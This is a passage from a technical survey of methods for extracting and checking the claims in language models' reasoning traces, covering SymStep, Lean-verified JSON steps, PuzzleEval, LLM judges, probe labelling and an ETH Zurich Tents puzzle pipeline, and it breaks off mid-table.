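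```

A regular expression reads the line, which contains exactly one atomic claim. The claim then goes to a constraint propagator, a program that keeps a list of the values still open to each person. Write Π(p, a) for the values still open to person p for attribute a. At the start this set contains every value. The propagator applies four rules:

- For a claim that p has v, it rejects the claim if v is not in Π(p, a). Otherwise it reduces Π(p, a) to v alone and removes v from everyone else's set.
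- For a claim that p does not have v, it removes v from Π(p, a).
- If any set becomes empty, it reports a contradiction.
- If a set shrinks to a single value, it treats that value as established and applies the first rule to it.

The model then receives a confirmation or a description of the contradiction and writes its next line. A second version, SymStep+G, adds a hint after each accepted line that names the open entry with the fewest remaining values and lists those values.

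### Consistency with earlier lines

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have a cat, a dog and a fish between them. The clues are "Bob has the fish" and "Alice does not have the dog", so Alice must have the cat and Carol the dog. Now suppose a model writes these three lines:

| Line | Result | Values still open |
|---|---|---|
| DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Fish | accepted | Alice: fish; Bob: cat, dog; Carol: cat, dog |
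| DEDUCE: Bob, pet, Fish | rejected | unchanged |
| DEDUCE: Bob, pet, Cat | accepted | Alice: fish; Bob: cat; Carol: dog |

The first line contradicts a clue, but the propagator accepts it because the published rules compare each claim only with earlier accepted claims, not with the clues. The second line restates a clue, but the propagator rejects it because Alice already has the fish. After the third line, only the dog is left for Carol, and the puzzle counts as solved. The accepted claims are consistent with each other, but two of the three pets are assigned to the wrong people.

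The propagator cannot show that a claim follows from the clues because it has no entailment test like the one in *FoVer*. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the propagator can accept a fabricated claim that fits the earlier ones. Yet their feedback message, "Correct deduction accepted", overstates what the program has established.

Even the guarantee of consistency is somewhat limited. Suppose a model claims, in three separate lines, that Alice, Bob and Carol each do not have the cat. The published rules accept all three lines because each person still has two open values, although someone must have the cat. The propagator reports a contradiction only later, for example when the model gives Alice the dog and both Bob and Carol are left with only the fish.

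### What SymStep achieved, and why

Usmanova and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. The table gives the number of problems solved. ZebraLogicBench is a published set of logic grid puzzles, and they used 35 of the smaller ones.

| Method | Their own grid puzzles (14) | ZebraLogicBench (35) | Scheduling puzzles (6) | Algebra questions (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
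| Answer only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Chain of thought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| SymStep | 12 | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| SymStep+G | 14 | 34 | 4 | 31 |

The gains on grid puzzles are large, but catching false claims contributes little to them. Usmanova and colleagues tested hints and reports of contradictions separately on six puzzles, running each puzzle three times. With only hints, the model solved the puzzle in all 18 runs. With only reports, it solved 72 per cent, and in the failed runs it got stuck in loops without contradicting itself, so the propagator rarely had anything to reject.

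The propagator helped mainly by doing part of the reasoning. It filled in about 60 per cent of the entries automatically, and in a printed transcript some of its hints list just one remaining value, which gives the model the answer. The scores therefore measure the model and the propagator together, not the accuracy of the model's own claims.

The zero scores for chain of thought may also be unreliable. When Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten of the puzzles with Claude Sonnet, a larger model, every method without a propagator scored zero. They attribute this to the program that read the final answers, which they had adjusted to Haiku's terse style and which missed answers in Sonnet's longer format. SymStep was unaffected because its answers come directly from the propagator.

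SymStep attributes Haiku's zeros to errors that build up in free prose. It gives one example, in which the reasoning correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer but the final line lists him as the teacher. This is a real error, and SymStep prevents it by taking the answer from the accepted claims. However, an answer extractor that failed on long responses would produce the same zeros, so only reading the responses by hand could show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

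### JSON steps with Lean formulas

A claim in SymStep does not name its premises, so nobody can check from the line alone whether it follows. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a format that includes the premises. The model first reasons in free prose, then writes a summary in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. Each step has four fields: an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion, and the logical rule. The conclusion is a formula in the syntax of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

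In one of their examples, premise h₃ states that Hattie has moral courage, and h₄ states that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. The first step of the model's summary is:

```
{
  "id": "s1",
  "dependencies": ["h₃", "h₄"],
  "conclusion": "stands_up_for_principles Hattie",
  "rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"
}
```

A formal prover then tests whether h₃ and h₄ entail the conclusion. In this format, the model states each deduction step explicitly and the question supplies its premises as formulas, so nobody has to translate finished prose into logic. The test would also flag the first line of the pet example, because no set of clues entails that Alice has the fish.

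Chen and colleagues used the checks to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was correct but any step failed, and 0.1 if only the format was correct. They compared it with the same model trained on answers alone, testing both on hard questions from ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems. The two were almost equally accurate, at 93.0 and 91.3 per cent. With the step rewards, 76.1 per cent of responses had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, compared with 22.0 per cent without them.

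A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged which reasoning was sound. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found them accurate, though slightly too strict on the responses with JSON steps. Twenty verdicts is a small sample, but the difference is far too large for occasional strictness to explain.

SymStep also points out that a response can pass every formal check and still contain unsound reasoning, because the extracted steps may not cover all of it. The prover checks only the summary, so a response can earn the full reward even if its prose contains a false claim that the summary leaves out.

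### The price of prescribing a format

Prompting for a fixed format makes extraction nearly certain, but it can also change the reasoning. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that asking for structured output lowered performance on reasoning and writing tasks in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. The loss came mainly from the request in the prompt, and forcing the output to follow a grammar added little to it.

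How much a required format lowers accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent in every format, while a Haiku model lost 36 percentage points under structured output. Even a strong model can lose accuracy when the task is hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on competition mathematics when it had to answer in JSON. Haiku also did worse on SymStep's algebra questions, solving 31 of 35 with ordinary chain of thought but only 23 with one deduction per line. It needed the hints to get back to 31.

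*The Format Tax* finds that most of the loss disappears if the model reasons freely first and formats the result afterwards. Chen and colleagues use this order. It protects the reasoning, but the prover then checks a restatement, in which the model may have tidied up or omitted a bad step. In SymStep, every line is part of the working, but the model writes it under instruction and in reply to a program that corrects and guides it. The move lists in the Apple study interfere less with the prose between attempts, but nobody checks that prose.

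Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the purpose. For someone building a reliable puzzle solver, exact checking is a clear gain, and it doesn't matter that the model would have reasoned differently without the format. The same applies to training, where the aim is to change how the model writes. But a researcher who wants to know how often a model makes false claims in its ordinary reasoning needs an extractor that works on free prose, because these experiments don't show that the error rate there would match the rate on DEDUCE lines.

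## Extraction by a language model alone: PuzzleEval and labels for probes

A researcher who extracts claims with a language model doesn't have to prescribe a format. Given "Stuart lost 7 pounds, so he must be on the caveman diet", the model can replace "he" with the name and return "Stuart is on the caveman diet". However, the list of claims is now model output too, so it may differ between runs on the same trace, and someone has to check its precision and recall. If the model also labels the claims as true or false, those labels need checking as well.

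### The three calls in PuzzleEval

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, built an early pipeline of this kind. They collected 274 logic grid puzzles from a puzzle website and had five models solve them step by step: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their metric, PuzzleEval, makes three calls to GPT-4o for each trace:

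1. GPT-4o labels the steps in order and extracts the final conclusion of each, leaving out clues and earlier conclusions that the step only repeats.
2. It turns each conclusion into pairs of items that the step accepts or rejects. If a step puts Sam in 2015 and rules out 2014, the pairs are "Sam – 2015" and "Sam – not 2014".
3. It compares the pairs with the gold table, which is the puzzle's known solution, and marks each one correct or incorrect.

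If step i has nᵢ pairs and cᵢ of them are correct, the step scores cᵢ/nᵢ. The average correctness score of a trace with m steps is the mean of these values:

ACS = (1/m) × (c₁/n₁ + … + cₘ/nₘ)

One of the puzzles matches four dieters with their diets and the pounds they lost. This is its gold table:

| Pounds lost | Name | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Raymond | vegan |
| 5 | Wesley | gluten-free |
| 7 | Stuart | caveman |
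| 9 | Tom | dairy-free |

One clue is that the gluten-free dieter lost 2 pounds more than Raymond. In its fourth step, GPT-4 repeats the clue and concludes that the gluten-free dieter must have lost 9 pounds and Raymond 7. If we work through the calls by hand, the first drops the clue and keeps "the gluten-free dieter lost 9 pounds and Raymond lost 7". The second turns this into "gluten-free – 9" and "Raymond – 7". The gold table has the dairy-free diet beside 9 and Stuart beside 7, so the third call marks both pairs incorrect and the step scores 0/2.

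But later in the same step, GPT-4 writes that Stuart lost 7 pounds and is not Raymond, so it will have to come back to this clue. An extractor could reasonably take that as the final conclusion and return only the pair "Raymond – not 7", which is correct. The step would then score 1 instead of 0, although the trace and the gold table are the same.

The other steps that reach a new conclusion are easier to read:

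| Conclusion | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The vegan dieter lost 3 pounds. | vegan – 3 | 1/1 |
| Stuart is on the caveman diet. | Stuart – caveman | 1/1 |
| The gluten-free dieter lost 9 pounds and Raymond lost 7. | gluten-free – 9; Raymond – 7 | 0/2 |
| Tom lost 9 pounds. | Tom – 9 | 1/1 |
| Wesley is on the dairy-free diet and Tom on the gluten-free diet. | Wesley – dairy-free; Tom – gluten-free | 0/2 |
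| Raymond is on the vegan diet. | Raymond – vegan | 1/1 |

The trace scores 4/6, or 0.67. It would score 0.83 under the other reading of the fourth step. GPT-4's final table swaps two diets, so it counts as a failure.

The conclusion about Tom is correct, but it doesn't follow from the reasons given. GPT-4 bases it on Tom being the only person left, but Raymond has no number yet either. Tyagi and colleagues labelled this step by hand as a right conclusion from a wrong premise. PuzzleEval gives it full marks because it checks only whether the conclusion is true.

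### A comparison that code could do

The third call needs no language model. If row(x) is the row of the gold table that contains item x, then an accepted pair (a, b) is correct exactly when row(a) = row(b), and a rejected pair is correct exactly when row(a) ≠ row(b). A few lines of code could check this with very little compute and give the same result every time. Using GPT-4o adds a chance of error to the only step in the pipeline that could be done with certainty.

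The puzzle also lists every permitted name, diet and number, so a program could reject any pair that contains an unlisted item and treat "dairy free" and "dairy-free" as the same entry. But it could not determine whether the model had really accepted "Tom – 9" in its trace, which depends on the first two calls, where prose is interpreted.

PuzzleEval has one useful safeguard. According to its published description, GPT-4o receives the gold table only in the third call, so it cannot use the solution to correct a wrong claim while extracting the conclusions and pairs.

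### High step scores and almost no solved puzzles

GPT-4-Turbo had the highest average correctness score, 0.59, but it got only 14 of the 274 final tables right, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini Pro averaged 0.58, Claude 3 Opus 0.54, Llama-2-13B 0.41 and Mistral-7B 0.27. Llama-2-13B solved one puzzle. These models date from April 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they still show that a model's average correctness score can be much higher than the share of puzzles it solves.

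Part of the gap arises because one wrong entry fails the whole final table, while one bad step takes away only a fraction of a trace's score. Tyagi and colleagues also found that sound steps came mainly in the first half of a trace and errors mainly in the second half, where they make the final answer wrong.

The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a puzzle with four rows, an accepted pair chosen at random is correct one time in four, and a rejected pair three times in four. The published averages combine both kinds of pair, so a model that mostly rules pairs out can score well by guessing.

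The two measures can move in opposite directions. On 60 of the smallest puzzles, asking GPT-4-Turbo to plan before solving raised its average correctness score from 0.61 to 0.62, while the number of puzzles it solved fell from 12 to 9. Both changes are small and may be due to chance.

Tyagi and colleagues do not compare PuzzleEval's pairs or scores with human annotations. They report about 86 per cent agreement, on 20 traces, for a different tool, the Auto-evaluator, which uses GPT-4o to sort each sentence by whether its premise and conclusion are right or wrong. The use of these categories is not entirely consistent. The worked example in the tool's prompt labels a restated clue as having no conclusion, while the hand-labelled dieting trace marks a restated clue as a right premise with a right conclusion.

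These results don't show how much of the 0.59 reflects GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning and how much reflects GPT-4o's reading of it. To find out, a person would have to list the pairs in a sample of traces and compare that list with GPT-4o's.

### Why a model's verdict on a whole trace is unreliable

Outside puzzles, there is often no gold table for intermediate claims, so researchers may ask a language model whether the reasoning is sound. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge on six sets of questions, four of them in mathematics. For each set, they used 50 traces that human annotators considered valid and 50 that contained mistakes.

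When GPT-3.5-turbo judged a whole trace at once, it mostly answered "Correct". With two worked examples in the prompt, it accepted 97 per cent of the valid traces but caught only 7 per cent of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for approving every trace. Ling and colleagues counted evasive replies such as "not applicable" as approval, which may have somewhat exaggerated the model's bias towards approving traces.

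They suspected that irrelevant material was distracting the model, so they had it check one step at a time, with only the premises that step needed. To make this possible, they prompted the solver to write in a format called Natural Program, which numbers every statement and cites the premises of each step. One of their examples is about buying five apples at half price:

- #1. Alice gets 5 apples.
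- #2. Each apple costs $2, but Alice gets 50 per cent off.
- #5 (by #2). The price per apple is $1.
- #6 (by #1 and #5). The five apples cost $5.

To check #6, the judge sees only #1, #5 and #6, and ends its reply with "yes" or "no". A trace S is valid only if all of its steps are:

V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₙ)

The results show that narrowing the premises was not enough by itself:

| What the judge received | Valid reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
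|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, all earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, needed premises only, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step, needed premises only, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

The best version still missed almost half of the errors. It did well on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it correctly judged 84 per cent of both valid and faulty reasoning. On a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, it caught only 6 per cent of errors, perhaps because every step depends on all the earlier ones. The comparison with whole traces is also inexact, because the faulty examples in the step-by-step tests were single steps.

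Asking the judge repeatedly did not help much. On one set of arithmetic problems, raising the number of votes per step from one to ten increased the share of faulty reasoning caught from 38 to 40 per cent. Majority voting corrects random slips but not mistakes that the model makes nearly every time.

The method also requires each step's premises to be identified correctly. In one trace, ChatGPT subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the statement that contained 0.35. The judge rejected the step, although the arithmetic and the answer were right. An extractor that overlooks a premise would cause the same kind of rejection, and the error would be attributed to the model that wrote the trace. The judge also missed an actual error, in which ChatGPT misread "pennies" as an amount of money instead of a type of coin.

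Ling and colleagues also used the judge to discard traces it found faulty before a vote on the final answer, and accuracy fell slightly. On closely contested GSM8K questions, the judge removed 46.2 per cent of the traces with a right answer. Of those removed, 76.3 per cent contained faulty reasoning, so most removals were justified even though they left the right answer with fewer votes.

Newer models are better judges than GPT-3.5-turbo, but finding the faulty step is still difficult, as the disagreements between models and physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' study show. When a puzzle has a known solution, there is no reason to risk a model's misjudgment.

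### Extracted answers as labels for a probe

Interpretability researchers also use extraction to label training data for probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. Training one requires thousands of labeled hidden states, and a language model can produce the labels cheaply.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, wanted to find out whether hidden states contain information about the correctness of an intermediate answer. By this they mean an answer to the whole question that the model reaches partway through its trace, before it goes on to check or reconsider. They prepared the data in five steps:

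1. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines.
2. They started a new chunk at any paragraph with a keyword such as "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" or "verify".
3. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the chunks and the true answer. In a single call, it extracted the answer at the end of each chunk, if there was one, and graded it as true or false.
4. They merged each chunk that had no answer with the closest one that had.
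5. They took the hidden state e from the model's last layer at the last token of each chunk, and paired it with Gemini's grade.

The probe is a network with at most one hidden layer. It computes the probability p that the answer is correct:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In many cases, the best settings found in the search had no hidden layer, which suggests that the information is easy to extract.

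### How accurate the probes were

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on six open reasoning models, using three sets of mathematics questions and one set of logic questions. They measured performance mainly with ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the ROC-AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH set and 0.67 on the logic questions.

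The probes' plain accuracy on MATH ranged from 80 to 89 per cent across the six models. These figures are less impressive than they look because most intermediate answers were correct. In the MATH training data for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 76.9 per cent of the chunks had a correct answer. If the test data were similar, a probe that always predicted "correct" would have been right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the trained probe. The GSM8K probe for QwQ-32B labelled 99 per cent of correct answers as correct but was only 83 per cent accurate overall, so it evidently labelled nearly every answer correct.

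The probes were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers with a predicted probability of about 80 per cent were correct. Zhang and colleagues report an expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed shares, of below 0.1. This is true for most of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, but three had errors of 0.13 or 0.14. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material. A probe trained on MATH for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

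They then tested whether the probe could save computation. Working through R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH, they stopped at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability exceeded a threshold:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | none |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent for the probe with the same amount of computation. The probe's scores are therefore useful in practice, despite the faults in its labels. A live system would also need to recognise when a chunk has just ended with an answer, which Gemini did for the training data.

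### How an extraction error becomes label noise

Label noise, meaning wrong labels in a dataset, can arise in several ways in this pipeline. If a word problem is about people waiting for a train, the keyword "wait" may split the trace in the middle of a calculation. Gemini may then mistake a subtotal at the break, such as 12, for the model's answer and grade it false. If Gemini overlooks a real answer, the merging step attaches the chunk containing it to a neighbour, and the hidden state at that answer drops out of the data.

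The combined call also shows Gemini the true answer during extraction, so Gemini may extract that answer from a chunk that only comes close to stating it. The probe would then be trained on a hidden state labeled correct, even though the answer was not stated at that point in the trace. PuzzleEval avoids this by supplying the solution only after extraction.

The effect on the results depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a fraction r of the labels is flipped at random and a probe is really right with probability a. Its measured accuracy is then

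a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

With a = 0.90 and r = 0.05, this gives 0.86, so random noise makes the probe look worse than it is. The noise also distorts the probe's confidence. Even when an answer is certain to be correct, its label is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so a probe perfectly calibrated to the labels will predict 0.95.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose Gemini tends to grade answers false when the surrounding text is hesitant. Hesitant text probably leaves traces in the hidden states, so the probe can learn to match Gemini's labels by detecting hesitation rather than wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues took their test labels from the same extractor as their training labels, so this mistake would raise the probe's test score. They report no human check of the labels. A person could estimate the error rate by reading a random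 sample of the 3,380 test chunks for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH.

Later work shows that the wording of a trace is a strong clue. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on two Qwen3 models to predict whether the final answer was right, so their labels did not depend on a language model's reading of each chunk. The probes reached 0.81 on the same measure. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one. The difference was less than 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states.

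Their probe was also poor at finding where the reasoning failed. On the larger model, it gave a passing score to 81 per cent of the wrong traces in which a single step had ruined a solution that could until then have succeeded. No single probe, at either model size, located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It studies models that reuse the same layers several times, and compares their hidden states with the text early in the reasoning, before the text states any answer. After 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.758, while surface features of the text scored only 0.515. However, the test included just 45 incorrect answers, and the paper reports that across questions the hidden states don't beat every reader of the visible text. A probe can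 also predict correct answers just by recognising easy questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) therefore balances its samples by difficulty, and it still finds an early signal.

### Labels from forced answers

A researcher can do without the extractor by cutting the trace short and making the model answer immediately. The prompt in *SABER* (2026) ends by opening the box in which the model normally writes its final answer, so a fixed pattern can extract the answer that follows. *LYNX* (2025) trains a probe to predict whether an answer forced at certain cue words would be correct. To reduce noise, *BLADE* (2026) keeps a label only if all forced completions from a given point have the same outcome. The method works less well outside mathematics. *SpecExit* (2025) reports that the phrase "Final Answer is" fails in coding tasks, where the model keeps generating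 extra text.

But a forced answer may not yet appear as a claim in the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers and probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the trace up to the same point. Gemini could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate an answer, which gave it less reason to solve the question itself. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, forced answers and probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice well before Gemini could find it in the text. On harder science questions, all three methods improved at about the same rate.

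On the easy questions, then, a forced answer would often be a conclusion that the trace did not yet contain. Including it in a list of the trace's claims would be an error, though it is no problem for a study of when the model settles on an answer. Forcing also yields only an answer to the whole question, so a researcher who wants to check a trace's claim about one cell of a grid still has to find it in the prose.

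## Combining rules and a language model to extract claims: the ETH Zurich puzzle pipeline

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, combine fixed patterns with a language model to find claims about single puzzle cells in ordinary prose. Their pipeline runs both over the same trace, merges the results, and then has the language model compare the merged list with the text. They use the final list to draw each trace as a graph, with a node for every claim and arrows for the deduction steps.

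The puzzle prompt explains the rules, gives the board as text and asks for the finished grid as a JSON array. A program can read that grid directly, but the prompt doesn't restrict how the model words the claims in its trace. Berdoz and colleagues tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle but demonstrate the claim analysis on Tents, mainly with 85 traces that reached the right solution. The traces come from DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 235B. They also tested GPT-5 on the puzzles, but the traces of closed models are usually hidden.

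### A Tents solution as a list of claims

Tents has the same basic rules as the three-by-three puzzle described earlier. A tent may also stand next to a second tree, as long as the tents and trees can still be paired off. Some boards mark cells as grass, where no tent can go.

Berdoz and colleagues illustrate the extraction with a four-by-four board and a human-written solution. The solver uses only the totals for columns 1 and 2. The other totals below come from counting the tents in the solution.

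| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Tents in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | tree | | | 1 |
| Row 2 | | | | tree | 0 |
| Row 3 | | | | | 2 |
| Row 4 | tree | | | | 0 |
| Tents in column | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

With the row number first, so that (4,1) means row 4, column 1, the solution runs as follows:

1. The tree at (4,1) can have its tent only at (3,1) or (4,2). Column 2 has no tents, so the tent is at (3,1).
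2. The tree at (1,2) has (1,1), (2,2) and (1,3) beside it. Column 2 has no tents, which excludes (2,2), and column 1 already has its one tent, which excludes (1,1). The tent is at (1,3).
3. The tree at (2,4) has (1,4), (2,3) and (3,4) beside it. The first two touch the tent at (1,3), so the tent is at (3,4).

The published graph has 16 claims: three trees, two column totals, three lists of possible cells, five cells without a tent, and three tents. The text mentions claims at least 18 times, because the solver gives both the total for column 2 and the tent at (1,3) twice.

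In one sentence, the solver writes that column 1 can have only one tent and that this tent is already in place. This comes very close to asserting that column 1 has no tents left to place, but the graph does not include that claim. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about the number of claims even in this tidy, nine-sentence solution, and a model's trace is usually far longer and messier.

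### The eight types of claim

Berdoz and colleagues fix the types of claim in advance. For Tents there are eight, shown here with invented examples from the same board:

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | A cell has a tree. | There is a tree at (4,1). |
| Quota | A row or column has a certain total number of tents. | Column 2 has 0 tents. |
| Tent | A cell has a tent. | There is a tent at (3,1). |
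| NotTent | A cell has no tent. | (4,2) can't be a tent. |
| Remaining | A row or column has an exact number of tents left to place at this point. | Row 3 needs one more tent. |
| TreeCandidate | Only the listed cells are still possible for one tree's tent. | The tree at (4,1) can have its tent only at (3,1) or (4,2). |
| LineCandidates | Only the listed cells are still possible in a row or column. | In column 1, a tent can go only at (1,1) or (3,1). |
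| Contradiction | An assumption has led to something impossible. | But then column 1 would have two tents, which is impossible. |

The two candidate types are easy to confuse. A phrase such as "the only option is (3,1)" counts as TreeCandidate only if the same sentence, or one immediately linked to it, names the tree. Both types record the cells listed in the trace, even if the list is wrong. If a trace lists only (1,4) and (3,4) for the tree at (2,4), the extractor must not add (2,3). It also must not turn a list of possible cells into a Tent or NotTent claim unless a cell is later chosen or excluded in the trace.

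Each claim is a small structured record. This is how the solver's first list of possible cells would look, with the type on the top line:

```
TreeCandidate
  tree_r: 3          tree_c: 0
  cell_r: [2, 3]     cell_c: [0, 1]
  status: derived
  scope: MAIN
  source_sents: [S1]
```

The pipeline reads the two cell lists in parallel, so the first row number goes with the first column number. The status is "stated" for facts the puzzle gives (such as trees and totals), "tentative" for an assumption, and "derived" for everything else. The scope shows whether the claim belongs to the main line of reasoning or to an assumption, and the last field gives the sentence that contains the claim.

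A fixed set of types makes the claims easy to check, but some assertions don't fit any of them. The Remaining type requires an exact number, so "at most one more tent fits in row 3" has no type. General rules such as "tents may not touch" and statements about which tree a tent belongs to have no type either. A trace could put a tent in the right cell but pair it with the wrong tree, and the list would contain only the correct Tent claim. Any recall figure for this pipeline would therefore apply only to assertions that fit the eight types.

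Other puzzles need other types. The types for Sudoku include the digit in a cell, the digits ruled out for a cell, and the digits still missing from a row, column or box. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that having to write a new set of types for each kind of puzzle is a limitation.

### Coordinates, sentences and chunks

The record above gives row 3, column 0 for a tree that the solver places at (4,1), because the pipeline counts from 0 and the solver counts from 1. Models use both conventions, so before extraction a language model reads the trace and replies with only "0-based" or "1-based". Later prompts include this reply and ask for all coordinates in 0-based form.

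A wrong reply about the numbering would affect almost every claim. If the language model labelled the solution above as 0-based, the pipeline would leave the tent at (3,1) unchanged. Because the pipeline counts from 0, it would place the tent in the cell the solver calls (4,2), which has no tent. The tree at (4,1) would lie outside the board. This extraction mistake would make most of the solver's correct claims about cells look false. A trace that switches between conventions causes a similar problem, because neither reply is right for the whole trace. A program could guard against some of these mistakes by comparing the trees in the trace with those on the board under each convention.

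The pipeline then splits the trace into numbered sentences and groups them into chunks of roughly equal length, so that each fits into a prompt. On six-by-six Tents boards, responses from the three open models averaged between about 9,700 and 16,200 tokens.

Splitting the text into chunks can separate a claim from the context needed to interpret it. The extractor can record "so that cell is out" as a NotTent claim only if it can tell which cell is meant, and the coordinates may be in the previous chunk. A chunk may also begin after the word "suppose" but before the assumption is dropped, so the extractor may treat conclusions that depend on the assumption as ordinary claims.

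### Two routes through each chunk

Each chunk goes through two separate extraction processes, a pattern route and a from-scratch route.

The pattern route starts with regular expressions, which find plainly worded claims. A regular expression can extract the cell from "suppose there is a tent at (1,1)", but further rules are needed to mark the tent as only an assumption. GPT-5.2 therefore receives the text and the draft list of claims, and completes the list. According to the main description of the method, this step repairs badly formed records and fills in missing fields that the text directly implies.

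The prompt for this step also includes an instruction to add missing claims until the list contains every claim in the trace. Only the start of the pattern route is therefore rule-based, and GPT-5.2 can invent claims in this route as well as in the from-scratch route.

In the from-scratch route, GPT-5.2 extracts all the claims from the chunk without a draft list. The prompt limits it to what the text states or explicitly concludes. The model must also extract facts that a sentence uses as premises, with words such as "since", "given" and "because" as signals. From "since there is a tent at (1,3), there is no tent at (1,4)", it should return both a Tent claim and a NotTent claim.

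GPT-5.2 produces somewhat different lists in repeated runs on the same trace, even though the prompt describes the model as a "deterministic information extraction engine".

Using the same model twice may still help, because the two tasks differ. GPT-5.2 is less likely to miss a plain statement in a long passage if it starts from a draft list. But if the draft looks nearly complete, the model may search less thoroughly for missing claims. Extracting the claims from scratch avoids that risk.

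### Why the pipeline keeps repeated claims

If a trace makes the same claim in three sentences, the extractor must return it three times. The prompt explicitly forbids merging these occurrences.

The positions matter when the pipeline later recovers the deduction steps. In the human solution, the tent at (1,3) is first a conclusion and then a reason for excluding (1,4) and (2,3). If the list contained only the later mention, the tent would seem to have been placed without a reason.

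Berdoz and colleagues also compare how often each trace restates its claims with how closely its reasoning focuses on the solution. Traces with more restatements per claim tended to be slightly more focused (correlation 0.27). The researchers suggest that repeating key constraints may help a model keep to the solution, although a correlation can't establish this. For their graph measurements, they merge repeats of claims whose truth doesn't depend on how much of the puzzle has been solved. They can do this after extraction, but they couldn't recover repeats that the extractor had discarded.

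### Why implied consequences are forbidden

"Row 4 has 0 tents" implies that cells (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4) have no tents, but the extractor must return only the Quota claim unless the trace also mentions those cells. Berdoz and colleagues illustrate this rule with a row whose total is 0.

Without the rule, the list would mix the model's conclusions with the extractor's. A model might write that row 4 has no tents and then needlessly consider for several paragraphs whether there is a tent at (4,2). If the extractor had added "no tent at (4,2)", the list would wrongly include a conclusion the model had missed.

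Counting implied claims would also distort the accuracy figures. Suppose a trace on a seven-by-seven board makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. If two rows have no trees and totals of 0, adding a NotTent claim for each of their 14 cells would give 32 true claims out of 34, or 94 per cent, although the trace hasn't changed. Counting implied claims can also lower accuracy. If a trace wrongly gives a row's total as 0 when it is 2, the false Quota claim would produce two false NotTent claims as well.

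It is not always easy to separate the wording of a trace from its consequences. Berdoz and colleagues say that the completion step recovers "missing or implicit statements", which seems to conflict with the rule. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish between understanding a sentence and reasoning from it. If a trace names (4,2) and then adds "that one is out", an extractor has to work out that "that one" means (4,2) to understand the sentence. But it would have to solve part of the puzzle to get from a row total to a list of empty cells.

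### How an assumption gets its own branch

Models often test a cell by assuming that it has a tent and seeing what follows. Each such assumption opens a numbered branch, and every claim made under it carries the branch number. This invented passage follows the placing of the tent at (3,1):

| Sentence | Claim | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
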